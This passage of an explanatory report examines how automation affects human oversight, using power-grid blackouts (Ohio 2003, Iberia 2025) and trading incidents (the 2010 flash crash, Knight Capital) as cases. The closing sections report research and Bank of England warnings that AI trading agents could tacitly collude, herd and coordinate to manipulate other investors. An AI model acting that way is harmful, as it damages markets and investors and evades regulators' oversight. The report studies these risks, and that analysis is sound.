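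The operators' lack of awareness did not cause the first line to fail, but it kept them from dealing with the consequences. With working alarms, they would have known from 15:05 that they had to restore their safety margin. The rule allowed them 30 minutes, but the second line failed after 26, so even an alert crew might have lost it. They would then have had almost 34 minutes left.

According to the task force's simulations, cutting off 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about one-fortieth of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. The cut needed grew quickly during the afternoon as more lines failed.

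Nobody ordered the power cut, even in the 20 minutes after the supervisor's warning. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for shedding load and few switches that could disconnect customers remotely. It had never used a simulator to train its operators for such an emergency. An operator might also reasonably hesitate to black out part of a city to prevent something that might not happen. The task force recommended that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from lawsuits and retaliation.

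This is good evidence for Bainbridge's worry about who notices when an alarm fails, but weaker evidence that the grid had become too complex to supervise. A worker at the Perry nuclear plant saw swings on his instruments and phoned FirstEnergy to say, "I know something ain't right". FirstEnergy could have cut down the trees. It also lacked the large wall map of the grid that many other control rooms had, which might have shown the missing lines.

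### From one line to fifty million people

After the Sammis–Star line failed, relays determined most of what happened next. Many of them worked by dividing voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls sharply. A severe overload also lowers the voltage and raises the current. If the voltage falls to 90 percent of normal and the current doubles, the ratio falls to 45 percent of normal. A relay set to act below 50 percent would then disconnect the line, even though the line was only overloaded.

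Relays disconnected Sammis–Star and many later lines in this way. Each disconnection pushed more power onto other lines, where other relays did the same. After 16:08:59 the failures sped up and became too fast for people to stop. Less than two minutes later, most of the American Northeast and eastern Ontario had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, with too little generation of their own. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped.

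The blackout affected about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

Automatic equipment also limited the damage. Most of New England kept its power because it separated with enough generation to supply itself, helped by fast load shedding. The relays also protected expensive lines and generators. They were not designed to protect the grid as a whole and did so badly, and the task force found that nobody had coordinated their settings to limit a cascade.

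### Why a grid might settle near its limits

Large blackouts keep happening, even though engineers can cut down trees near power lines and repair faulty alarms after each one. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) looks for an explanation in how grids grow.

One abstract model of cascading failure has 1,000 identical parts with random loads. When a part fails, every other part has to carry a little more load, and any part that goes over its limit fails too. The important number is the average number of further failures each failure causes at the start of a cascade.

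| Average load, as a share of the limit | Further failures per failure | Chance that nothing fails | Typical cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 61% | Small; large ones are extremely rare |
| 80% | 1 | 37% | A wide range of sizes |
| 90% | 2 | 14% | An 80% chance that all 1,000 parts fail |

The middle row is the critical point. Below it, cascades tend to die out, and above it they tend to spread through the whole system. Even an increase in load from 80 to 90 percent greatly increases the risk of a widespread cascade.

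Near the critical point, cascade sizes follow a power law, so large cascades are rarer than small ones but much more common than they would be if failures were independent. Suppose the power law has an exponent of −2 and damage is proportional to size. Blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MW are then a tenth as common as those of 100 to 1,000 MW but ten times as damaging on average, so both groups do the same total damage. With an exponent of −1.6, the larger blackouts are about a quarter as common as the smaller ones and do about 2.5 times as much total damage.

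Blackout sizes in several countries roughly follow a power law. Dobson and colleagues report exponents from −1.3 to −2.0 for North America, depending on the data and the measure of size, and from −1.6 to −1.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. So grids seem to run near the critical point, although nobody aims for it.

The explanation comes from a simulation called OPA, after the institutions that developed it. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, combined growing demand, new generators and engineers' responses to failures. The simulation has a fast part, in which a blackout takes place within a day, and a slow part, in which the grid changes over years:

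1. Demand varies from day to day, and some lines fail at random.
2. The program shares out generation over the remaining lines at the lowest cost, and avoids cutting off customers if it can.
3. Each overloaded line may fail. The program shares out the power again, and repeats this until no more lines fail. The demand it can't supply is the size of the blackout.
4. Engineers then strengthen the lines that failed or were overloaded in the blackout.
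5. Demand keeps growing, by about 2 percent a year, and the whole process starts again.

Under the rules in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020), engineers multiply the capacity of each affected line by a fixed factor, and they add generators when spare generating capacity falls to a set level.

These rules push the simulated grid towards the critical point from both sides. If the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so engineers strengthen few lines and growing demand uses it up. If the lines are overstretched, frequent blackouts lead to many upgrades. This resembles Rasmussen's drift towards the safety boundary, except that each blackout pushes the grid back.

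The same rules can make a safety measure backfire. If better software prevents most small blackouts, engineers have fewer failures to respond to, so they strengthen fewer lines while demand keeps growing. When the software eventually fails to contain a disturbance, more lines are close to their limits and the cascade can spread further. Dobson and colleagues showed that an upgrade that at first reduced the number of blackouts could eventually make large ones more frequent.

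This is a clear mechanism for the second step of the claim, that organisations use up the capacity better management saves. But it assumes that engineers act only after a blackout. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers also respond to near misses and simulated failures. Software that reports each blackout it narrowly prevented could lead to more upgrades, if managers were willing to pay for them.

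OPA also leaves out the timing of events and many of the ways failures spread. It assumes the same voltage across the grid, so it could not have reproduced the Spanish blackout of 2025, in which voltage was the main problem. Demand also does not always grow. In the United States it was nearly flat for more than a decade after 2007, which should have weakened the pressure on spare capacity.

The agreement with blackout records is encouraging, but other processes can also produce power laws. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) argues that there is too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves in this way. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes another simulation in which engineers kept upgrading a growing grid, and large blackouts became exponentially rare. The paper's own simulations produced power laws only when protection was high or the network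 was close to breaking into pieces. OPA therefore shows how preventing small failures could lead to larger ones, but not how often this happens.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Portugal took up to 12 hours to recover and some regions of Spain up to 16. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, investigated for almost a year. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls this the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

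The trouble began with two episodes in the half-hour before the blackout, when power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, among other measures, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Because the voltage was too low during the swings, they had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage.

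The voltage began to rise again at 12:32:00. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If plants absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW they produce, for example, a cut of 500 MW removes 100 units of absorption just when the grid needs more.

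At 12:32:57 protection equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several regions over the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage further, so more generators disconnected. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and within five more seconds their last link to France had disconnected.

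Whether automation was at fault depends on which equipment one looks at.

| Equipment | How it worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Operators switched them by hand | About 42% of their capacity was not connected, and there was no time to connect it |
| Wind and solar plants | Automatic, in fixed proportion to output | They did not respond to the voltage |
| Large conventional generators | Automatic | Several gave less voltage support than the rules expected |
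| Overvoltage protection | Automatic | Some generators disconnected too early or without a delay |
| Emergency load shedding | Automatic | It worked as designed, but the designers had planned for low frequency |

Missing automation was at fault in the first row, and bad settings were at fault in the fourth. Wind and solar plants mostly followed the rules, but those rules were poor. Emergency load shedding is the most awkward case because it worked as designed but couldn't help. Cutting off customers corrects a shortage of generation, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

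Spain had also left very little margin between the highest voltage allowed on its grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its rules allowed the main network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with the usual European limit of 420, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some generators were set to disconnect before the voltage reached the legal limit.

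The way renewable plants controlled voltage mattered in the Iberian blackout, and engineers already know how to change it. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the claims by some commentators that renewable energy in general, or a lack of inertia, was to blame. Inertia is the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide. In the panel's simulations, more of it would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

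The blackout is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people lose control because they delegate too much. Operators had less than a minute between the start of the final rise and the first major disconnection, and they were still switching the reactors by hand. The panel recommends automating the switching. In Ohio, the operators had time but didn't know what was happening.

The claim still has some merit. Voltage control had become too fast for people partly because other parts of the grid had become automatic. Power Magazine lists rapid changes in output that follow market schedules among the factors contributing to the blackout. Once plants can change their output within seconds, voltage control has to be about as fast. But Spain built solar and wind plants for cheap, clean electricity, not because software had made complexity easier to manage, so this is at most a partial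 case of rebound.

Grid operators also had little information about small rooftop solar systems and no control over most of them. The investigation did not establish why some of the smaller generators reduced output or disconnected. But the protection settings were simple enough for people to check. The panel recommends that grid operators verify them and investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, to find bad settings before they contribute to a blackout.

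### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers' equipment can also disturb the grid when it disconnects to protect itself. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed in northern Virginia, an area with one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. The line's automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect it, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid.

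The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, found that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power rather than being disconnected by the utility. Many had equipment that switched them over after three voltage dips within a minute and kept them on backup until somebody reconnected them by hand. Generators were suddenly producing too much power, so frequency and voltage rose. Operators had to bring the voltage down, but there was no blackout.

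The loss was about the same size as the cut that could have saved the grid in 2003, but it was not deliberate. Planners are used to large generators failing, but they often treat customers as many small, independent loads. Suppose ten data centres each have a 1 percent chance of disconnecting during a storm. The chance that all ten disconnect is one in 100 billion billion if the disconnections are independent, but it could be close to 1 percent if the data centres all have the same settings and experience the same voltage dips.

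NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending that grid companies study how these customers behave during disturbances and set clearer requirements for them. Companies had to respond to the alert but did not have to follow the recommendations. Data centres could stay connected through longer or more frequent voltage dips, or at least return to the grid in stages. Their owners have a reason to resist, because disconnecting protects their expensive computers while the grid bears much of the risk. As AI increases demand for data centres, more of the grid's load will depend on how they are set to disconnect and reconnect.

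### AI in the control room

The automatic devices in these incidents followed fixed rules, such as a voltage limit or a count of three dips, and were not AI in the modern sense. This difference matters for oversight because an engineer can test a fixed rule before using it, even if the rule later acts too fast for anyone to intervene. A controller that learned its behaviour from data is harder to test in advance.

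Grid companies mostly use AI for work that a person has time to check, such as forecasting demand, wind and sunshine, inspecting equipment, and helping with planning. In 2025 California's grid operator began preparing a trial of generative AI to read and summarise reports on out-of-service equipment. The French operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents learn to manage a simulated grid, including by switching lines. In late 2026 relays and conventional controllers still carry out most actions that take less than a second, and human operators remain responsible for decisions such as deliberately cutting power to part of a city or restarting the grid after a blackout.

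Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a way to divide the work in future:

- AI acts alone where people are too slow, for example in balancing loads within milliseconds.
- AI runs steady operations and predicts maintenance needs while a person watches and can override it.
- A person approves each major action when operators restore service or reconfigure the network.
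- People set the goals and limits in a crisis, and AI works only within them.

They argue that AI copes well with variation that resembles its training data but may behave unpredictably in a new kind of crisis. This is a reasonable concern, but Spain's blackout was a new kind of crisis that was over in less than 90 seconds. People could have controlled it only by deciding beforehand what the machines should do, as stock exchanges do when they set the conditions for a trading halt. People would have had to anticipate overvoltage, or choose a limit that worked even if they didn't know the cause.

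This division of work between AI and operators is better suited to a slow emergency like Ohio's. An AI system could have compared FirstEnergy's data with the phone calls from a neighbouring utility and pointed out that the alarms had stopped. It could then have recommended a cut in demand, and a person would have had time to approve it. In the coverage model, this would raise checking capacity without giving AI control of the grid. The operators would still need another way to notice if the AI stopped working, because it could fail unnoticed as the alarms did.

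According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act also cover AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, though the Act does not prohibit fully automatic operation. When an action takes milliseconds, people can oversee the system only by testing it beforehand, monitoring its results, and being able to take it out of service.

### Whether grids are becoming less reliable

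The usual statistics do not show the rise in interruptions that one might expect if automation were steadily pushing grids beyond human control. The average customer in Germany lost power for about 22 minutes in 2006 and about 12 in 2024, while renewables grew from roughly a tenth of the electricity supply to more than half. Excluding major events such as hurricanes, Americans have lost power for an average of about two hours a year since 2013, with no clear trend. Including those events, the average in 2024 was about 11 hours, mostly because of three hurricanes.

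These averages are a poor guide to the risk of cascades, though, because most interruptions start on local networks, when a branch falls on a wire or a cable fails, and Germany's figure excludes exceptional events. A ten-hour blackout would add 600 minutes for each customer affected, as much as fifty years of ordinary interruptions in Germany. A grid could become better at handling everyday faults and more exposed to a rare collapse, as OPA predicts, and the averages would show only the improvement until a collapse happened.

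A 2009 study by Paul Hines and two colleagues found that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite improvements in technology. This does not show that automation was making them more frequent. The United States then made reliability standards mandatory, as the task force on the 2003 blackout had urged, and the eastern grid had no cascade comparable to that blackout in the next two decades. One grid over two decades is too little evidence to tell whether the new rules worked or the region was lucky.

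Researchers could learn more by measuring how close grids run to their limits on ordinary days. If OPA is right, spare capacity should shrink after operators get better at preventing small failures, unless planners deliberately preserve it. Grid companies already calculate these margins for their own use. Comparing a company's margins before and after it introduces new control software would show whether the company kept the extra safety or used it to carry more power.

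## Algorithmic trading from the 2010 flash crash to AI agents

Software took over share trading much faster than it took over the running of power grids. By 2010, programs did more than half of the trading in American shares, often faster than a person could notice a price change. Exchanges could no longer count on people to step in when something went wrong, so they came to depend on rules that stop trading automatically.

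An electronic exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called an order book. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A large order to sell uses up the offers to buy at the highest price, then the next-highest, and so pushes the price down. A market is liquid if it has enough offers to absorb large orders without the price moving much. Market makers supply many of these offers. They buy and sell all day, earn the spread, and avoid holding much for long. High-frequency traders do something similar with very fast programs, but they also trade ahead of price changes they expect.

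### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average had fallen about 2.5 percent. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

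FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the report on what happened next by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had made one at least as large within the previous year, but partly by hand and over five hours.

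A program that ties its sales to volume can speed up its own selling. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but the same contract adds to the volume each time it changes hands. Suppose the program sells 1,000 contracts in one minute and then 9% of that minute's volume in the next. If each contract changes hands five times in the first minute, the volume is 5,000 and the program next sells 450. If each changes hands twelve times, the volume is 12,000 and the program next sells 1,080. Its sales grow when each contract trades more than about eleven times (1 ÷ 0.09) in a minute. Other traders produced most of the real volume, so this example illustrates the feedback but doesn't measure its size.

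High-frequency traders at first bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of all volume. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but increased their holdings by only about 200. By then, offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

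At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard, called stop logic, halts trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than 6 index points, about half a percent. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Traders can still submit or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarts with an auction. The mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51, but the price steadied after the pause and then rose. By 3:08 it was almost back where it had started.

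A separate crisis in individual shares began around the time of the pause. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves down when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could manage only a few securities. Others stopped offering to buy. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that market makers never expected anyone to accept.

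Each shutdown made sense for the firm, but together they removed the buyers that everyone needed. Manual trading was available as a backup but had far too little capacity, much as Bainbridge might have predicted. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, so someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $20 did not.

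### Whether one seller caused the crash

The official report treats the 75,000 contracts as the main trigger. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected the next day. It pointed out that the fund's contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. The fund also sold more than half of them while the market was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the sales during the rise are hard to reconcile with the view that the order alone pushed prices down.

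Total volume is a poor measure, however, because so much of it came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used confidential records of every E-mini trade to distinguish traders building up or reducing a position from those only passing contracts on.

| Contracts | Prices falling (2:32 to 2:45) | Prices rising (2:45 to 3:08) |
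|---|---|---|
| Net sales by fundamental sellers | 83,599 | 110,177 |
| Net purchases by fundamental buyers | 49,665 | 110,369 |

The fund sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling, roughly 42 percent of the fundamental sellers' net sales. That is far more than 5 percent, but still less than half. The table also shows that the fundamental sellers sold more contracts in total during the recovery than during the crash, though over a longer period. The main change was that buyers came back. This supports the view that the pause helped but can't prove it, since lower prices alone might have attracted buyers a few seconds later.

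Kirilenko and his co-authors also studied the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts, out of more than 15,000 that traded that day. These accounts did not cause the crash, because they never held enough contracts. Together with the slower market makers, they held at most about 6,000, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The high-frequency traders also did not suddenly change their behaviour. In the version of the paper published in 2017, Kirilenko and his co-authors found that the relationship between prices and these traders' holdings stayed the same as prices fell, while the relationship changed for the slower market makers.

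The earlier version still concluded that the fast traders made the crash worse. Suppose only 100 offers to buy remain at 1,000.00. Fast traders who notice this sell into those offers, then immediately offer to buy at 999.75, the next price down. On an ordinary day, this makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner. It also often leaves slower market makers holding contracts just before the price falls, so they may protect themselves by holding fewer. In a market already short of buyers, the same tactic uses up offers faster and speeds the fall. A program can therefore contribute to a crash without any change in how it trades. The researchers could not measure how much this cost the slower traders, because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after they published their first results.

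Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers a different explanation, that the links between markets broke down. Normally, when someone sells a large number of E-minis, other traders buy them and immediately sell a fund that holds the same shares, so buyers in both markets absorb the sale. The paper argues that when these links broke, the seller was left with only the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, adds that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. The paper calls its evidence "suggestive", which seems right because it studies a single afternoon.

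If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, tight coupling protected the market until the coupling failed. That doesn't fit a simple reading of Perrow, but the lines of a power grid also both protect and endanger it. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the official report, that the connections between markets had made the problem worse and that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. He pleaded guilty, but it is doubtful that his orders caused the crash.

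The investigators took almost five months to publish an explanation of 36 minutes of trading, and experts disputed it for years. The stop logic halted trading without anyone needing to understand the cause. This is encouraging for oversight because it means people can prepare a way to stop a system they can't follow. It worked partly because the E-mini trades in only one place and a five-second halt harms nobody.

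### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing new software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. One of its functions, called Power Peg, had been out of use since 2003 but was still in the program. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares they wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled, but this did no harm as long as nobody switched it on.

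In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's switch to activate it. A technician installed the new code on seven of the company's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, so nobody noticed. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, and the eighth started buying and selling without limit.

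Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code, but they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute while the problem lasted. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the message "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned Knight, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

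At the opening, senior staff saw that an unusually large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too.

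At Credit Suisse in 2007, people asked the right questions and accepted poor answers. At Knight, people saw that something was badly wrong and tried to understand it before stopping it. They could have disconnected the company from the market without knowing what Power Peg was. But disconnecting a firm that handles a tenth of the market is drastic and would have angered customers, and Knight had no instructions for when to do it.

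The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole incident. It is therefore weak evidence that trading systems had become too complex for people to oversee, and better evidence that speed makes ordinary carelessness much more expensive. A clerk who had misunderstood an instruction could not have made 4 million trades before someone noticed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its systems traded on leftover test data, and had fixed only that particular problem. Knight had already merged with a rival when the SEC fined it $12 million, in the first case brought under a rule requiring brokers to limit such risks before their orders reach the market.

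### Price spikes faster than human reaction

Much smaller crashes are common. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors reported 18,520 sudden spikes and drops in American share prices between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within a second and a half. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in danger, so people could not have reacted to the fastest of these events while they were happening.

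Johnson's team found that the very short events followed a different statistical pattern from longer ones. They took this as a sign that below about a second, the market consists of machines reacting to machines, with many programs using similar strategies. If they are right, these events clearly show that people have built a system they can oversee only beforehand and afterwards.

Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon gave a more mundane explanation in a 2012 paper. American rules generally forbid an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. A trader can avoid the delay this causes by sending a "sweep" order, which the exchange can fill immediately on the trader's assurance of having already dealt with the better prices elsewhere. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange.

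Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,200 shares. Exchange A has offers to buy 100 shares at $20.00 and 100 more at each two-cent step below that. Exchange B has offers to buy 100 shares at $19.99 and 5,000 at $19.98. The trader sends 100 shares to B, which satisfies the rule, and the other 1,100 to A. The price on A falls ten steps to $19.80, a 1 percent drop in a few milliseconds, while B's offer to buy 5,000 shares at $19.98 goes unused. This is a crash by Johnson's definition, though it involves only one impatient seller.

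Golub and his colleagues examined four especially volatile months and found that sweep orders had started about two-thirds of the small crashes. This considerably weakens the idea that most of them came from programs reacting to one another, although it leaves about a third unexplained. Regulators can rewrite a poorly designed routing rule, which makes it much easier to correct than an uncontrollable population of machines.

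### Circuit breakers, and the day they got in the way

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows a system when it crosses a limit. The United States had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the flash crash was too small to trigger them. In June 2010, exchanges also began pausing trading in individual large companies' shares for five minutes after a 10 percent price move. They later replaced this rule with limit-up limit-down, which prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price.

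| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop logic (E-mini, 2010) | Stop orders would move the price by more than 6 index points | A five-second pause, then an auction |
| Limit-up limit-down | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | A five-minute pause in that security |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | A 15-minute halt, or an early close at 20% |
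| Kill switch | A person or a preset limit activates it | Cancels a firm's orders and blocks new ones |

For large companies, the band is usually 5 percent above and below the recent average price, so a share that has averaged $40 over the past five minutes can trade only between $38 and $42. The band would have prevented the one-penny trades of 2010. A kill switch would probably have saved Knight most of its money if someone had been willing to use it, or if the $2 million limit had activated it.

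On 24 August 2015, these safeguards contributed to the disruption in American markets. Share prices had fallen sharply in China, and American markets opened in a panic. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late because the exchange was still looking for a fair opening price. Limit-up limit-down then caused about 1,300 trading pauses in fewer than 500 securities, mostly exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade throughout the day).

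Market makers keep the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it owns. If the fund gets too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares. This requires knowing what the shares are worth and being able to trade them. Many shares were paused or had not yet opened, so market makers could do neither, and some stopped trading the funds. Fund prices dropped, hit their price bands and triggered more pauses, which made other securities harder to price. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 26 percent at its lowest point that morning, while a rival that owns the same shares fell by about 8 percent.

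This is close to Perrow's point that safety precautions can add complexity and create new kinds of accident. In 2010 the pause in the E-mini stopped trading in one contract for everyone at once. In 2015 hundreds of linked securities paused at different times, so some prices were unavailable while others that depended on them kept moving. The damage was mostly over within an hour, and exchanges later changed how they reopen paused securities.

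A badly chosen limit can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and ended it for the day after 7 percent. Because the two limits were so close together, investors had a reason to sell before trading ended for the day. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, once within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. American exchanges have a wider gap between their limits. They halted the whole market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time without the confusion of 2015.

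### What faster trading bought

Automated trading has also made ordinary trading cheaper. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld published some of the best evidence in 2011. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, which made automated trading much easier. It phased in the change over several months, so the researchers could compare shares that already had it with shares that did not. More automated trading narrowed the spread between buying and selling prices, mainly for shares in large companies. The number of shares on offer at the best price also fell, so someone selling 100 shares gained more than someone selling 100,000.

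Testing the claim about complexity requires comparing similar systems with and without automation, and this design comes close to that. It shows a benefit on normal days but can't reveal much about rare crashes. A market may be cheaper to use almost every day and still be more fragile on rare occasions.

There is good evidence that as technology got faster, traders demanded still more speed. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief differences in price between the E-mini and the largest fund that tracks the same index. The first trader to spot one can make an almost certain profit. A typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. Firms had spent heavily to be faster than one another, and the two markets had become much more tightly coupled, but the profit from each difference had hardly changed.

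This is one of the clearest examples of the second step of the claim, in which organisations use an improvement to couple their systems more tightly. As a remedy, Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges match orders in batches many times a second, so that being a millisecond faster would rarely matter. A tenth of a second between auctions would make no difference to almost all human investors. It would still be too short for a person to check anything, but it would remove much of the reason to go faster.

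### From trading programs to AI agents

The programs at Knight and the mutual fund followed fixed rules, like the relays on a power grid. An AI agent could choose its own trading strategy, and central banks have become steadily more concerned about that possibility.

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank had warned in a letter that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In the same letter, it disagreed with a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a wait-and-see approach and said it was already running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial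 System* (2026).

In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further on human oversight in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that regulators did not write their rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a person approve every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". In the E-mini, for example, traders made about 1.03 million trades on 6 May 2010. Checking each one for 30 seconds would have taken about 8,600 hours, or a full day's work for more than 1,000 people, and prices would have moved long before anybody approved a trade.

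Breeden also said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. So as of mid-2026, the danger she described was largely a forecast. She was concerned that trading agents might respond similarly to the same event and make a fall in prices worse. She suggested that authorities consider a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models and asked whether agents' goals could include the public interest.

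The first idea has a good precedent in the circuit breakers. The second is much harder, because somebody would have to define the public interest precisely enough for a trading agent to pursue it. For example, a pension fund that sells during a crash can protect its members, but its selling can also make the crash worse.

The Bank is studying herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Their Project Logos puts agents built on language models into a simulated market to learn which features of an agent's design make it follow the others. Researchers can repeat a simulated crash hundreds of times and change one feature at a time, which nobody can do with a real crash. But the findings will apply to real markets only if the simulation resembles them closely, and an agent might behave differently when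 the money is real.

Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Agents can collude without communicating or being programmed to do so. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, working with Yan Ji, had earlier found that simple learning programs in a simulated market could settle into trading less aggressively against one another, because each learned by trial and error that competing hard lowered its profits. This kind of collusion leaves no messages or agreement for a regulator to find.

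Newer work by Dou and Goldstein deals with AI that plans ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Economists have known the basic strategy since at least 1990. A speculator buys early to push the price up, then sells at a higher price to the feedback investors who buy in response to the rise. The strategy works better if several speculators act together, but until now they have needed to trust one another. If AI agents can coordinate without an agreement, the strategy may become more common. This result is theoretical, and there is no evidence yet that AI agents are doing this in real markets.

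### When many agents share a few models

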